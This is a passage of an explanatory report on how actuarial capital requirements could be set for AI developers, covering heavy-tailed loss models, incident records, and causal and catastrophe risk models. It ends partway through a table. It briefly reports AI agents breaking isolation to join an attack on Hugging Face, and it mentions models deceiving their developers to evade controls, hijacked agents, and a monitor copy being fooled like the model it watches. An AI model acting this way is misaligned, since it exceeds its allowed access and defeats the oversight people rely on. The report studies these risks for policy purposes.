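A pool in which two firms each pay half of every loss has the same problem. Each firm pays less for its own loss but also pays for the other's. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that when independent Pareto losses have an infinite mean, pooling makes a member more likely to run out of capital, whatever amount it holds above the smallest possible loss. The effect grows with the number of members. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) derives a growth rate that, in terms of α, is n^(1/α − 1) for n risks, so at α = 0.7 each member of a ten-firm pool would need about 2.7 times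 as much capital as it would alone. The same paper acknowledges that models this extreme may not be relevant in practice.

If losses have a finite mean, pooling them cannot raise value at risk at every confidence level, but it can raise it at the level a regulator chooses. Three companies, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a $2 billion disaster, need about $25 million each at 99.5%. If they had one owner, the chance of a disaster would be 0.6%, which is above the 0.5% cut-off, so the requirement would jump to $2 billion. A developer could exploit this by splitting its riskiest products among subsidiaries. Expected shortfall is harder to game this way. In this example, it would be about $2.5 billion in total for the three separate companies and $2.1 billion if they were combined.

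### Putting a limit on the loss

An authority can always get a finite expected shortfall by capping the loss. Some cap must exist because the money in the world is finite, but the expected shortfall may depend heavily on where the authority sets it. For the developer with α equal to 1, expected shortfall at 99% is about $33 billion with a cap of $100 billion, $56 billion with a cap of $1 trillion, and about $102 billion with a cap of $100 trillion, which is somewhat less than a year of world output. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can mislead. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024), a related paper, shows that a similar penalty for pooling remains when the cap is high enough.

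Capping the loss estimate at the firm's own assets would make the capital requirement circular. A company cannot lose more than it has, so a laboratory with $1 billion of assets would have a maximum loss of $1 billion, however dangerous its models were, and the financially weakest firms would get the lowest requirements. The harm could still exceed what the firm can pay, which is the judgment-proof problem.

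A legal limit on liability has a similar effect. If the law caps a developer's liability at $10 billion and a model does $100 billion of damage, the other $90 billion falls on victims or taxpayers. That may be a sensible arrangement, but the authority should calculate the full harm first and then say who bears the part above the limit.

An openly declared cap would let the authority use expected shortfall even if it doubted that the average loss was finite. Suppose the state agrees to cover losses above $50 billion. The illustrative developer's expected shortfall at 99% is then $2.7 billion, not much below the uncapped $3.0 billion. If α were 1, it would be about $26 billion instead of infinite. The authority would have to publish the size of the risk it had passed to the state.

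### Whether one year is the right period

The standard period has little to do with how fast a risk changes. Embrechts and colleagues explain that it should cover the time a firm in trouble needs to raise new funds and correct the problem. A year is plausible for a developer on that basis, although investors may be slow to fund a laboratory whose model has just caused a disaster.

AI can change a lot in that year. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every four months, which makes it eight times as long after a year. Nobody has shown that losses grow at the same rate. If the frequency of large losses grew that fast, the illustrative developer would have about 34 of them over the year instead of ten, and its 99.9% value at risk would be about $10 billion instead of $4.6 billion.

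An authority that shortens the period also has to raise the confidence level to keep the same yearly standard. A firm with a 0.1% chance of running out of capital each quarter has a 0.4% chance over a year. For the illustrative developer, moving from a year to a quarter at 99.9% would cut the requirement from $4.6 billion to $1.8 billion without making anything safer. Keeping the yearly standard would take a quarterly level of 99.975%, and the formula would then give $4.6 billion again, because λ and 1 − q would both have fallen by three-quarters.

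Recalculating more often helps. An authority could keep the one-year period but require a new figure every quarter and before each major release. Solvency II's requirement covers business that an insurer expects to write over the next 12 months. A developer's figure should likewise include models it plans to release within the year and models it is already testing internally. The directive's article *Calibration standards* also lets an insurer use another period or risk measure in its own model, as long as policyholders get equivalent protection.

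A longer period is needed for a model whose weights have been published or stolen. A one-year requirement is based on the assumption that the firm can raise more capital or stop taking the risk when the year ends. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published or stolen weights. It would have to hold capital for as long as people could still use the model to do serious damage and victims could still sue.

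People also misread long return periods. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, criticises the 1-in-200-year standard for insurers by noting that 200 years earlier, Europe was just emerging from the Napoleonic Wars. Since then, cars, apartment blocks and digital finance have appeared, and legal systems have changed. His criticism applies even more to AI, where five-year-old records describe quite different systems. A 99.9%, or 1-in-1,000-year, standard makes sense only as a judgment about the many ways next year could go, and the authority should present it that way.

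### When exceeding the limit means a disaster

A bank whose losses exceed the 99.9th percentile of its loss distribution will probably fail, and its creditors or the state will bear the remaining losses, which regulators can plan for. An AI developer's losses beyond that level may take the form of deaths or a wrecked power grid.

Suppose ten developers resemble the illustrative one and each holds $4.6 billion. If their losses are independent, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will lose more than its capital within a decade. The average loss in that case would be about $14 billion, leaving more than $9 billion unpaid. A flaw shared by several developers could make them fail together.

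Raising the confidence level would leave fewer losses unpaid, but each extra nine multiplies the developer's capital requirement by 4.6, so a 99.99% level would require about $22 billion. Covering all losses up to $50 billion would require a level of about 99.997%. Holding this capital makes a disaster less likely only if it makes the developer more careful.

Nuclear regulators limit the chance of the accident itself, separately from any financial requirement. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that people nearby already face from other accidents. In practice the Commission uses simpler benchmarks, including one that a reactor's core should be damaged no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an industrial accident that kills 50 or more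 people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

Those limits are five to ten times stricter than the one-in-a-thousand chance that a 99.9% standard allows. An authority that used 99.9% to define acceptable danger would tolerate mass-casualty accidents more often than nuclear or industrial regulators do.

AI policy mostly sets thresholds for damage without specifying a frequency. SB 1047 and Anthropic's draft bill, for example, give dollar figures but no yearly probability above which the risk would be too high. Developers' safety frameworks tend to rely instead on capability thresholds, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies state how much risk is too much and use that to choose their capability thresholds. For everyday decisions, it recommends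 still relying mainly on capabilities, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably.

That caution is justified, but an authority setting capital is less able to avoid probabilities, because its formula requires one. It should also decide whether a tolerable-risk limit applies to each model, each developer or the whole industry. About 400 reactors operate worldwide, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, such an accident would happen every 25 years on average. The public cares about the total risk from AI, and an industry limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, split equally among ten developers, would allow each about 1 in 100,000. A developer that could not make a credible case that it met its limit would have to stop the dangerous activity, however much capital it held.

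## Estimating the tail from recorded incidents

The illustrative developer's requirement of $4.6 billion assumed ten losses a year above $10 million and a tail index α of 1.5. A real authority would have to estimate both numbers from records of past incidents. Banks have tried this for two decades with far better records than exist for AI, and their estimates of rare losses are still poor.

### What the records contain

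*Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) uses more than 700,000 losses that 74 large banks reported to the data consortium ORX. The data include only losses of at least €20,000 that appear in a bank's accounts. Each entry gives the amount, the region, the line of business, the type of event, and the dates when the event happened, was discovered and was recorded in the accounts. The researchers also had the banks' total income, so they could measure losses relative to the volume of business.

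AI incident records lack most of the data needed to estimate the tail. The public AI Incident Database relies on news coverage and voluntary submissions, so it misses unreported incidents. Court records provide another count, but it depends heavily on which lawsuits are included. In a database kept at George Washington University, Trout and colleagues found 173 lawsuits over generative and frontier AI filed from 2023 to 2025. Their report also cites a figure of about 800 AI-related suits by American consumers in 2025. A suit is only an allegation, and many parties settle privately, so the amount paid may never become public.

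For a capital authority, the worst gap in incident records is missing dollar amounts. Without them, a count of incidents can give a frequency but not the severity needed to estimate the tail. Most records also leave out exposure, meaning how much people were using the system. Ten failures in a million uses imply a much higher risk than ten in a billion. Records rarely include near misses, although these may be the only warning of a severe loss. Some failures leave no trace because, as Trout and colleagues point out, an agent can appear to work normally while it produces plausible but wrong results.

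### Incidents and usage from 2023 to 2025

Trout and colleagues tried to measure AI incidents relative to usage, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The companies' disclosures cover areas such as banned accounts, content moderation and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double.

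Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold, or roughly 100% a year, and the usage index rose 19-fold, or roughly 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one series gives a fall of between 69% and 89%.

The improvement looks much smaller in the only comparison within a single company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Better detection may explain part of the difference, since it increases the number of violations found.

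Trout and colleagues acknowledge the index's weaknesses. It has three annual data points, and some series have no figure for 2023. It combines harm that happened, misuse that a company stopped, and harm that a plaintiff alleges. Media attention raises the incident count, while growing familiarity with AI lowers it. Most of the usage figures concern consumers, and businesses have good reason not to disclose their failures. Most importantly, the index doesn't record the size of losses.

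A developer's capital has to cover its total losses, even if AI is becoming safer per use. If the illustrative developer's number of large losses doubled in a year, roughly as the incident index did, its capital requirement at 99.9% would rise from $4.6 billion to $7.4 billion with no change in the tail index. An authority should therefore ask developers for usage figures and forecasts as well as incident counts.

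The same report argues that the largest single losses are growing. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline a refund of a few hundred dollars. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over allegedly false claims in Google's AI search results, which it blamed for losing contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Wrongful death suits now under way could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

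That pattern suggests that the tail is getting heavier but does not prove it. The largest loss on record tends to grow as the number of losses grows, even if the tail stays the same. With α at 1.5, a 3.8-fold rise in the number of incidents would make the largest loss about 2.4 times as big. The jump from a refund to a lost contract is far greater than that, but the report selected these examples rather than listing every loss.

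### Reporting duties and the Hugging Face attack

New laws will produce better incident records, but not the ones a capital authority most needs. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, but within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. A separate article requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Trout and colleagues expect much of this data to be available only to regulators, so a capital authority would need a right of access.

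California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours. The California report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it doesn't have to include an estimate of the loss.

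SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft or alteration of model weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophe counts too, but the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. The only other reportable incidents are those in which a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. A costly failure that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage can therefore go unreported, though such failures would make up most of the illustrative developer's tail.

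The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how little a severe event may add to a loss record. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. There seems to be no public figure for the loss. Under ORX's rules, the attack would enter the data at the amount the companies booked for investigation and repairs. A $5 million loss, for example, would fall below the illustrative developer's $10 million threshold and be left out of the tail estimate.

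The loss might also take a long time to appear in the accounts. Aldasoro and colleagues found that banks took an average of 251 days to discover an operational loss and another 184 to book it. For improper business practices, which often end in court, the two delays totalled 827 days. On those averages, a loss from July 2026 would appear in September 2027 or, if it led to a long legal dispute, in October 2028.

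An authority could fill some of these gaps with little effort by requiring each report to give the loss so far, a range for the final loss, the amount of usage, and what stopped the incident from getting worse. The last item is a matter of judgment, but without it the Hugging Face attack looks like a minor incident with a small repair bill.

### From records to a capital figure

The loss distribution approach was by far the most common way for large American banks to turn such records into a figure under Basel II, according to Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*. Suppose the illustrative developer has recorded 500 losses in five years, 50 of them above $10 million. Its staff would go through four steps:

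1. Estimate the frequency. Fifty large losses in five years give a Poisson average of ten a year.
2. Fit a distribution to the sizes. For a Pareto tail, the estimate of α is 50 divided by the sum of ln(x/a) over the 50 losses, where x is the size of each loss and a is $10 million. In this example it is 1.5.
3. Simulate a year. A computer draws a number of losses from the Poisson distribution, draws a size for each one and adds them up. It does this a million times.
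4. Read off the quantile. The 99.9% value at risk is the yearly total that only 1,000 of the million simulated years exceed.

The answer is about $4.9 billion, which is the $4.6 billion from the single-loss formula plus an ordinary year's losses. However, simulating a million years adds no information about the tail beyond what the 50 real losses contain.

The 50 losses determine the frequency fairly well. A 95% confidence range for the true average runs from about seven to 13 a year, for which the single-loss formula gives a capital requirement of $3.7 billion to $5.5 billion. Uncertainty about the tail index, α, has a much larger effect on the requirement. The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses, so its 95% range runs from about 1.1 to 1.9, and the requirement could be anywhere from $1.3 billion to $43 billion.

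Dividing the data more finely makes this worse. Banks usually fit separate models to different types of event and lines of business, and Basel's classification has seven types and eight lines. Each combination, or cell, contains few losses, and staff must decide where each loss belongs. Ames and colleagues ask whether the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, was internal fraud or a bad business practice. The same large loss may leave the capital requirement unchanged if it is assigned to one cell but multiply it if assigned to another.

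Even with the 700,000 bank losses, the estimate depended on the method. When Aldasoro and colleagues treated the whole consortium as one firm, the loss distribution approach gave a 99.9% value at risk of €117 billion, or 11.8% of the banks' gross income. A simpler calculation from the average and spread of past losses gave €57 billion. Their version of the loss distribution approach modelled each year's average loss size instead of drawing every loss separately, so another version might have given a third figure.

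### Fitting only the largest losses

Small losses are common but provide little information about large ones. The peaks-over-threshold method therefore sets a high threshold u and fits a curve only to the amounts by which losses exceed it. The method does not require knowing the shape of the whole distribution because, by a theorem that holds for a wide class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution when u is high enough.

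If N of n recorded losses exceed u, the formula that Embrechts and colleagues give for the tail can be written as

P(X > x) ≈ (N/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. For a heavy tail, ξ is 1/α. Setting the probability equal to p and solving for x gives the loss that a single incident exceeds with probability p:

x = u + (β/ξ) × [(N/(n × p))^ξ − 1]

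The developer has N = 50, n = 500 and u = $10 million. Suppose the fit gives ξ = 0.67, which corresponds to α = 1.5, and β = $6.7 million. One loss in a thousand then exceeds about $215 million. But the developer has about a hundred losses of all sizes a year, so its one-in-a-thousand-year loss is one loss in 100,000. The formula again gives $4.6 billion for that loss. This extrapolates from 500 records to an event 200 times rarer than one loss in 500.

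The method also requires choosing a threshold. A low threshold brings in ordinary losses that do not follow the tail's shape, while a high one leaves too few losses to fit. Embrechts and colleagues say there is no easy way to choose. They summarise simulations by McNeil and Saladin, who drew losses from known distributions to find how many the method needed for its estimates to be close enough to the true values. The table gives the number of recorded losses required, with ranges where it depended on the threshold.

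| Distribution of losses | To estimate the loss that 1 in 100 exceeds | To estimate the loss that 1 in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, a lighter tail | 167–250 | 250–333 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 250–333 | 667–1,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The last row applies only when a tenth of the losses exceed the threshold. With a lower threshold, which three-tenths of the losses exceeded, none of the samples McNeil and Saladin tried was large enough. Embrechts and colleagues themselves describe the standard of accuracy as somewhat arbitrary.

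At a hundred losses a year, the illustrative developer would need seven to ten years of data if α were 2 and 20 years if α were 1. These are best-case figures, because the simulated losses were independent and came from a distribution that never changed. They are also for estimating the one-in-1,000 loss, whereas this developer's yearly 99.9% standard requires estimating the one-in-100,000 loss. If its large losses followed an exact Pareto distribution, estimating the capital requirement to within about 20% would take roughly 3,600 losses above $10 million, or 360 years of data.

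Without extrapolating, an authority would need about 1,000 years of losses to observe a one-in-1,000-year total even once. Ten similar developers pooling their records would need a century to collect as many company-years, and a shared flaw would make those years less informative. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks' own or pooled data could meet the 99.9% standard. They judged many of the difficulties "insurmountable" and proposed changing the rules. Mignola is the ORX chairman whose similar criticism Central Banking reported.

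Embrechts and colleagues accept standard methods for losses that recur under stable conditions, such as booking errors. They class fraud and incompetence as mostly non-repetitive and argue that no capital charge could have saved Barings. They recommend better control over the sources of huge losses, and would leave that mainly to supervisors. Among AI incidents, a chatbot's wrong answers about refunds resemble booking errors, and there will soon be plenty of them to count, but there is no such history for an attack by hundreds of agents on another company.

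### How much depends on the tail index

Suppose an authority knows that the illustrative developer has ten losses a year above $10 million but is unsure of the tail index, α. The next table varies only α. The middle column shows how many of the 50 large losses in a five-year record should exceed $100 million.

| Tail index α | Losses above $100 million in five years | Value at risk at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
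| 2 | 0.5 | $1 billion |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | $4.6 billion |
| 1.1 | 4 | $43 billion |
| 1 | 5 | $100 billion |
| 0.8 | 8 | $1 trillion |

A record with one loss above $100 million would fit either of the first two rows. A record with four or five such losses would be typical of α = 1.1 or α = 1, but the requirement is more than twice as high at α = 1. Chance alone can easily add or remove two such losses over five years.

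Ames and colleagues show the same problem in real but disguised data from an American bank. They fitted a lognormal distribution to one category of the bank's losses and found that many pairs of parameters matched the data almost equally well. Depending on the pair, the capital requirement could have been $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion.

One new loss can also greatly change the requirement. If the developer's sixth year began with a loss of $5 billion, adding it to the 50 would reduce the estimate of α from 1.5 to about 1.3 and raise the requirement to almost $13 billion. The developer would have to find the extra money just after losing more than its previous requirement. This loss is the best evidence about the tail, although statisticians often discard such outliers. Ames and colleagues add that a bank's requirement goes up after a large loss even if the bank has fixed the cause.

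Another approach, which the Basel Committee took in 1996, is to estimate a less extreme loss and multiply it. This would make the requirement more stable, but the multiplier still depends on an assumption about the tail. Scaling a 99th-percentile loss to the 99.9th percentile requires a factor of 3.2 if the tail index α is 2, 4.6 if it is 1.5 and 10 if it is 1.

### Why AI losses break the assumptions

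All these methods treat past losses as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, an assumption that fits AI losses less well than bank losses. Embrechts and colleagues doubted it even for banks, whose large losses may come in clusters and whose databases often lack older losses.

AI systems change so fast that an authority might discard the older losses, but that would make its estimate less precise. With only the latest year's ten large losses, the 95% range for the illustrative developer's α would run from about 0.6 to 2.4, which is too wide to be useful.

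Courts and regulators can also change the size of losses even if the technology stays the same. Ames and colleagues report that the fines and penalties American regulators imposed on financial institutions rose from $31 billion in 2012 to about $62 billion in 2014, as cases from the financial crisis were settled. A first large judgment against a frontier developer could have a similar effect, because it would change what later victims could expect to recover.

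When many businesses use the same model, it is unclear what counts as one loss. Suppose a faulty update costs 1,000 businesses $1 million each. If these are counted as separate losses, the tail estimate excludes them all because each is below the $10 million threshold, even though together they come to $1 billion. Banks had this problem when careless mortgage lending led to many legal claims, which Ames and colleagues say came to dominate the industry's databases. An authority should group losses by cause, although this requires each report to include enough technical detail to trace the cause. It should use scenarios to estimate how far one fault could spread, since recorded incidents show only how far past faults spread.

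Selective reporting also distorts the tail. *Estimation of Operational Value-at-Risk in the Presence of Minimum Collection Threshold* (Chernobai, Menn and colleagues, 2010) showed that ignoring the minimum loss a database records, typically about $10,000, biases the estimate. That bias is fairly easy to correct because the analyst knows the threshold. It is harder to correct for AI incidents, where inclusion often depends on whether a journalist noticed.

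Gaps in the public record can distort the estimate even if the developer doesn't lie. Suppose the press reports every loss above $100 million but only a fifth of those between $10 million and $100 million. The illustrative developer's public record would then contain too few medium-sized losses. A simple estimate from the share of recorded losses above $100 million would put α at about 0.85 instead of 1.5 and the requirement at $85 billion. If confidential settlements instead hid half of the losses above $100 million and everything else became public, the same method would give a requirement of about $1.7 billion.

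Pooling data across firms provides more losses to estimate from, but some may not be relevant. After the LIBOR scandal, banks that had never helped to set the rate could face higher capital requirements because the shared data included other banks' penalties. ORX removes details that would identify a bank, so the unaffected banks could not easily show that a loss was irrelevant to them. AI developers would have the same problem with the multi-billion-dollar copyright suits over training data, which are little help in estimating the cost of an agent attacking a hospital. Pooled AI records should therefore describe what happened, even if that makes them somewhat less confidential.

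### Borrowing a tail from banks or cyber risk

An authority with too few recorded AI losses to estimate a tail index might take one from another field. The published estimates of α described earlier range from 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses and from 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, so the cyber tail appears heavier.

Aldasoro and colleagues found a similar pattern. For all operational losses, moving from the simpler calculation to the loss distribution approach roughly doubled value at risk. For cyber losses, the simpler calculation gave a value at risk of 0.25% to 0.65% of the banks' income, but a method that captured the heavy tail gave about 4.2%, more than six times the top of that range. Cyber incidents were a small part of past losses but could account for about a third of total value at risk. The cyber figures are rough because the database had no category for cyber incidents,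 so the researchers approximated one from categories such as system failure and hacking damage.

Cyber losses are probably a closer match for AI than bank losses are, since AI and cyber losses can both spread through software that many firms share. But using the tail index for cyber losses produces absurd capital requirements. For the illustrative developer, the range for banks gives a requirement of $22 billion to $5 trillion, and the range for cyber losses gives $5 trillion to $46 trillion. The highest figure is more than the United States produces in a year. No developer could hold that much capital, and a tail fitted to much smaller losses is not evidence that a single firm could cause damage on that scale.

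The developer's own loss records can support an estimate of less extreme losses. With α between 1.1 and 1.9, the single loss that the illustrative developer should expect to exceed about once in ten years is between $110 million and $660 million. This range spans a factor of six, compared with more than thirty for the one-in-1,000-year figure. Ames and colleagues propose using this difference by having the regulator fix the shape of the tail for all banks, while each bank estimates only the scale from its own losses. For AI, the authority would have to defend its choice of α as a judgment, since no existing set of incidents could confirm it.

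## Building scenarios and causal models where losses are missing

The worst accidents may have no past losses to fit a model to. Engineers and insurers have dealt with this by breaking an accident into steps. Even if the whole sequence has never happened, some of its steps have, and people can estimate the others one at a time.

### How nuclear engineers did it

The Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No accident at an American nuclear power plant had yet harmed the public, so his team estimated the risk from records of how often pumps, valves and pipes failed, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment.

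An event tree works forward from a first fault. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in ten. The whole sequence happens once in a million years. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Say the cooling fails if the power goes out or if both of two pumps fail. If the chance of losing power is 0.75% and each pump has a 5% chance of failing, both pumps fail 0.25% of the time (5% × 5%). The total chance of cooling failure is then about 1%, which is the one in 100 used in the event tree.

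WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group led by Harold Lewis endorsed the method but judged that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The study had ranked small leaks and human error above the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. Its ranking of the dangers held up better than its probabilities, and an AI authority should expect its first models to be more reliable for ranking dangers too.

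Multiplying probabilities also understates the risk when failures share a cause. The two pumps fail together one time in 400 only if their failures are unrelated. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, they fail together about 0.7% of the time, nearly three times as often. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables that served many of the safety systems. An AI developer that uses one copy of a model to monitor another has a similar weakness, because a trick that fools one copy may also fool the other.

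### Catastrophe models and accumulation risk

Insurers adopted a similar approach to hurricanes and earthquakes. A catastrophe model has three parts:

- hazard, meaning how often events of each strength strike each place;
- exposure, meaning what the insurer covers there and what it is worth;
- damage, meaning how much of that value an event of a given strength destroys.

A computer simulates many thousands of years of storms and adds up the claims from each one. The exposure part of the model counts houses built on the coast since the last big storm, which past claims would miss. Insurers learned the limits of past claims from Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which cost them about $15 billion and bankrupted several.

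Accumulation risk is the danger that one cause produces many losses at once. For hurricanes, insurers can assess it with a map of buildings, because a storm damages only those in its path. A computer worm can reach any firm that runs the same software, so cyber insurers had to map which firms depend on which suppliers instead. In 2018 the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that if a leading cloud provider went down for three to six days, American businesses would lose roughly $7 billion to $15 billion.

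Insurers may carry this risk without knowing it. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, recall the NotPetya attack of 2017, after which insurers found cyber losses in policies that weren't written with such losses in mind. They used insurers' public statements to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few underlying models was the only truly new problem. They quote an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not easily price a model provider's mistake that hit many customers.

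In a catastrophe model for AI, the hazard might be a faulty update or a hidden instruction that hijacks agents. The exposure is the businesses that use the AI model and what they let it do, and the damage is what each one loses before somebody stops the incident. Suppose 200,000 businesses run agents on one developer's model, and 5% of them let the agents change live data without approval. If a faulty update costs each of those 10,000 businesses $200,000 before the developer withdraws it, the total loss is $2 billion. If twice as many businesses allowed unapproved changes, the loss would be $4 billion, even with the same AI model. The developer can supply most of the exposure figures, though only its customers can see some of the permissions. But the probability of a faulty update has to be estimated by judgment.

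Trout and colleagues report that three providers are behind over 80% of deployments. This concentration makes the worst loss bigger even if the average stays the same. Suppose a fault at every provider at once would cost businesses $10 billion, and each provider has a 1% chance of a fault in a year. If three providers share 80% of the market equally, there is about a 3% chance of losing $2.7 billion. If 20 providers share it, there is about an 18% chance that at least one has a fault, but each fault costs only $400 million. The average loss is $80 million a year in both cases. The 80% figure is only a rough guide to exposure, because a chatbot that answers questions counts the same as an agent that controls a payment system.

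Nor can a developer reduce this risk by signing up more customers. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show this with a short formula. Let q be the chance of a shared failure, A the average loss per customer when it happens, and B the average loss when it doesn't. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer falls towards

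q(1 − q)(A − B)²

and no further. With a 1% chance of a shared failure, an average loss of $1 million if it happens and $10,000 if it doesn't, the average loss per customer is about $20,000. Its standard deviation stays above $98,000, however many customers there are. Without the shared failure, it would shrink towards zero.

Damage can also spread beyond the firms that use the model. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. A capital authority has to decide how much of these losses to include, and most of them would probably never lead to a legal claim against the developer.

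### From test scores to dollars

AI developers mostly test what their models can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score measures a source of danger, but not how likely or how severe the harm would be. It proposes first laying out the causal steps from the capability to the harm, then estimating each step using test scores as inputs.

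Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried this for nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Many of them work, like Touzet, at the research organisation SaferAI. They chose the scenarios, broke each one into factors, and estimated the damage without AI. They then picked tests that could indicate how much AI helps the attackers, asked experts to translate test results into changes in the factors, and combined everything by simulation. Each model has the form

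expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, the estimated loss without AI is 10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the chance that an attempt succeeds, calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of the attack, such as getting into the network, moving through it and encrypting the data.

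The estimate of ten groups rests on several assumptions. The researchers began with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware suppliers and assumed that 200 of them were groups of around ten people. They assumed that 40% of those attack firms of the right size, which left 80. They applied 40% again for groups that both steal and encrypt data, which left 32, and then 29% for groups that get in through software flaws. Sources disagreed widely on how common it is to both steal and encrypt data, and the researchers chose 40% because it was the most directly usable figure. Their estimate ranges from one to 40 groups.

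Test results enter the estimates through two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Cybench contains hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ask experts how a factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. When a new model appears, its score determines which estimate applies, so the researchers don't have to question the experts again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tried this earlier with one benchmark and one factor. Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are weak. For example, neither benchmark tests negotiation, so Murray and colleagues tied success in extorting a ransom to Cybench, partly because it includes cryptography.

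The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part answered questions about only the small-firm ransomware model. Each expert gave 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop run by skilled forecasters and answered again. This process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight models the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer in the role of five different specialists.

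The language model also answered for the ransomware scenario, so its estimates can be compared with those of the human experts. With AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025, its estimates of expected annual damage ranged from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th. With AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases in damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The language model's answers were close to theirs on probabilities but up to 70% lower on quantities such as the number of attackers. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the best AI of the time would reduce damage. The researchers attributed this partly to answers with narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average.

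An authority would need to do a lot more work to turn these figures into a capital requirement. They describe the average yearly damage from one kind of attack worldwide, so the authority would still have to decide how much of that damage came from a given developer's model and how much the law would make the developer pay. The ranges show uncertainty about that average, but capital depends on how bad a single year could be. Murray and colleagues say that the damage from one attack probably has a heavy tail, which their method doesn't model separately, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The figures are also out of date. Trout and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system.

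### Three steps, each uncertain by a factor of ten

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, intend the same approach to cover loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes, but they have tested it only on cyber attacks. They cite a simpler formula from another group, which multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if they do. With "misuse" widened to include a failure of control, it can serve for the hypothetical company with a possible $2 billion disaster. Until now its chance has simply been 1 in 500. Suppose instead that experts give these ranges for the coming year:

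| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The company's model can bring down many customers' systems | 5% | 50% |
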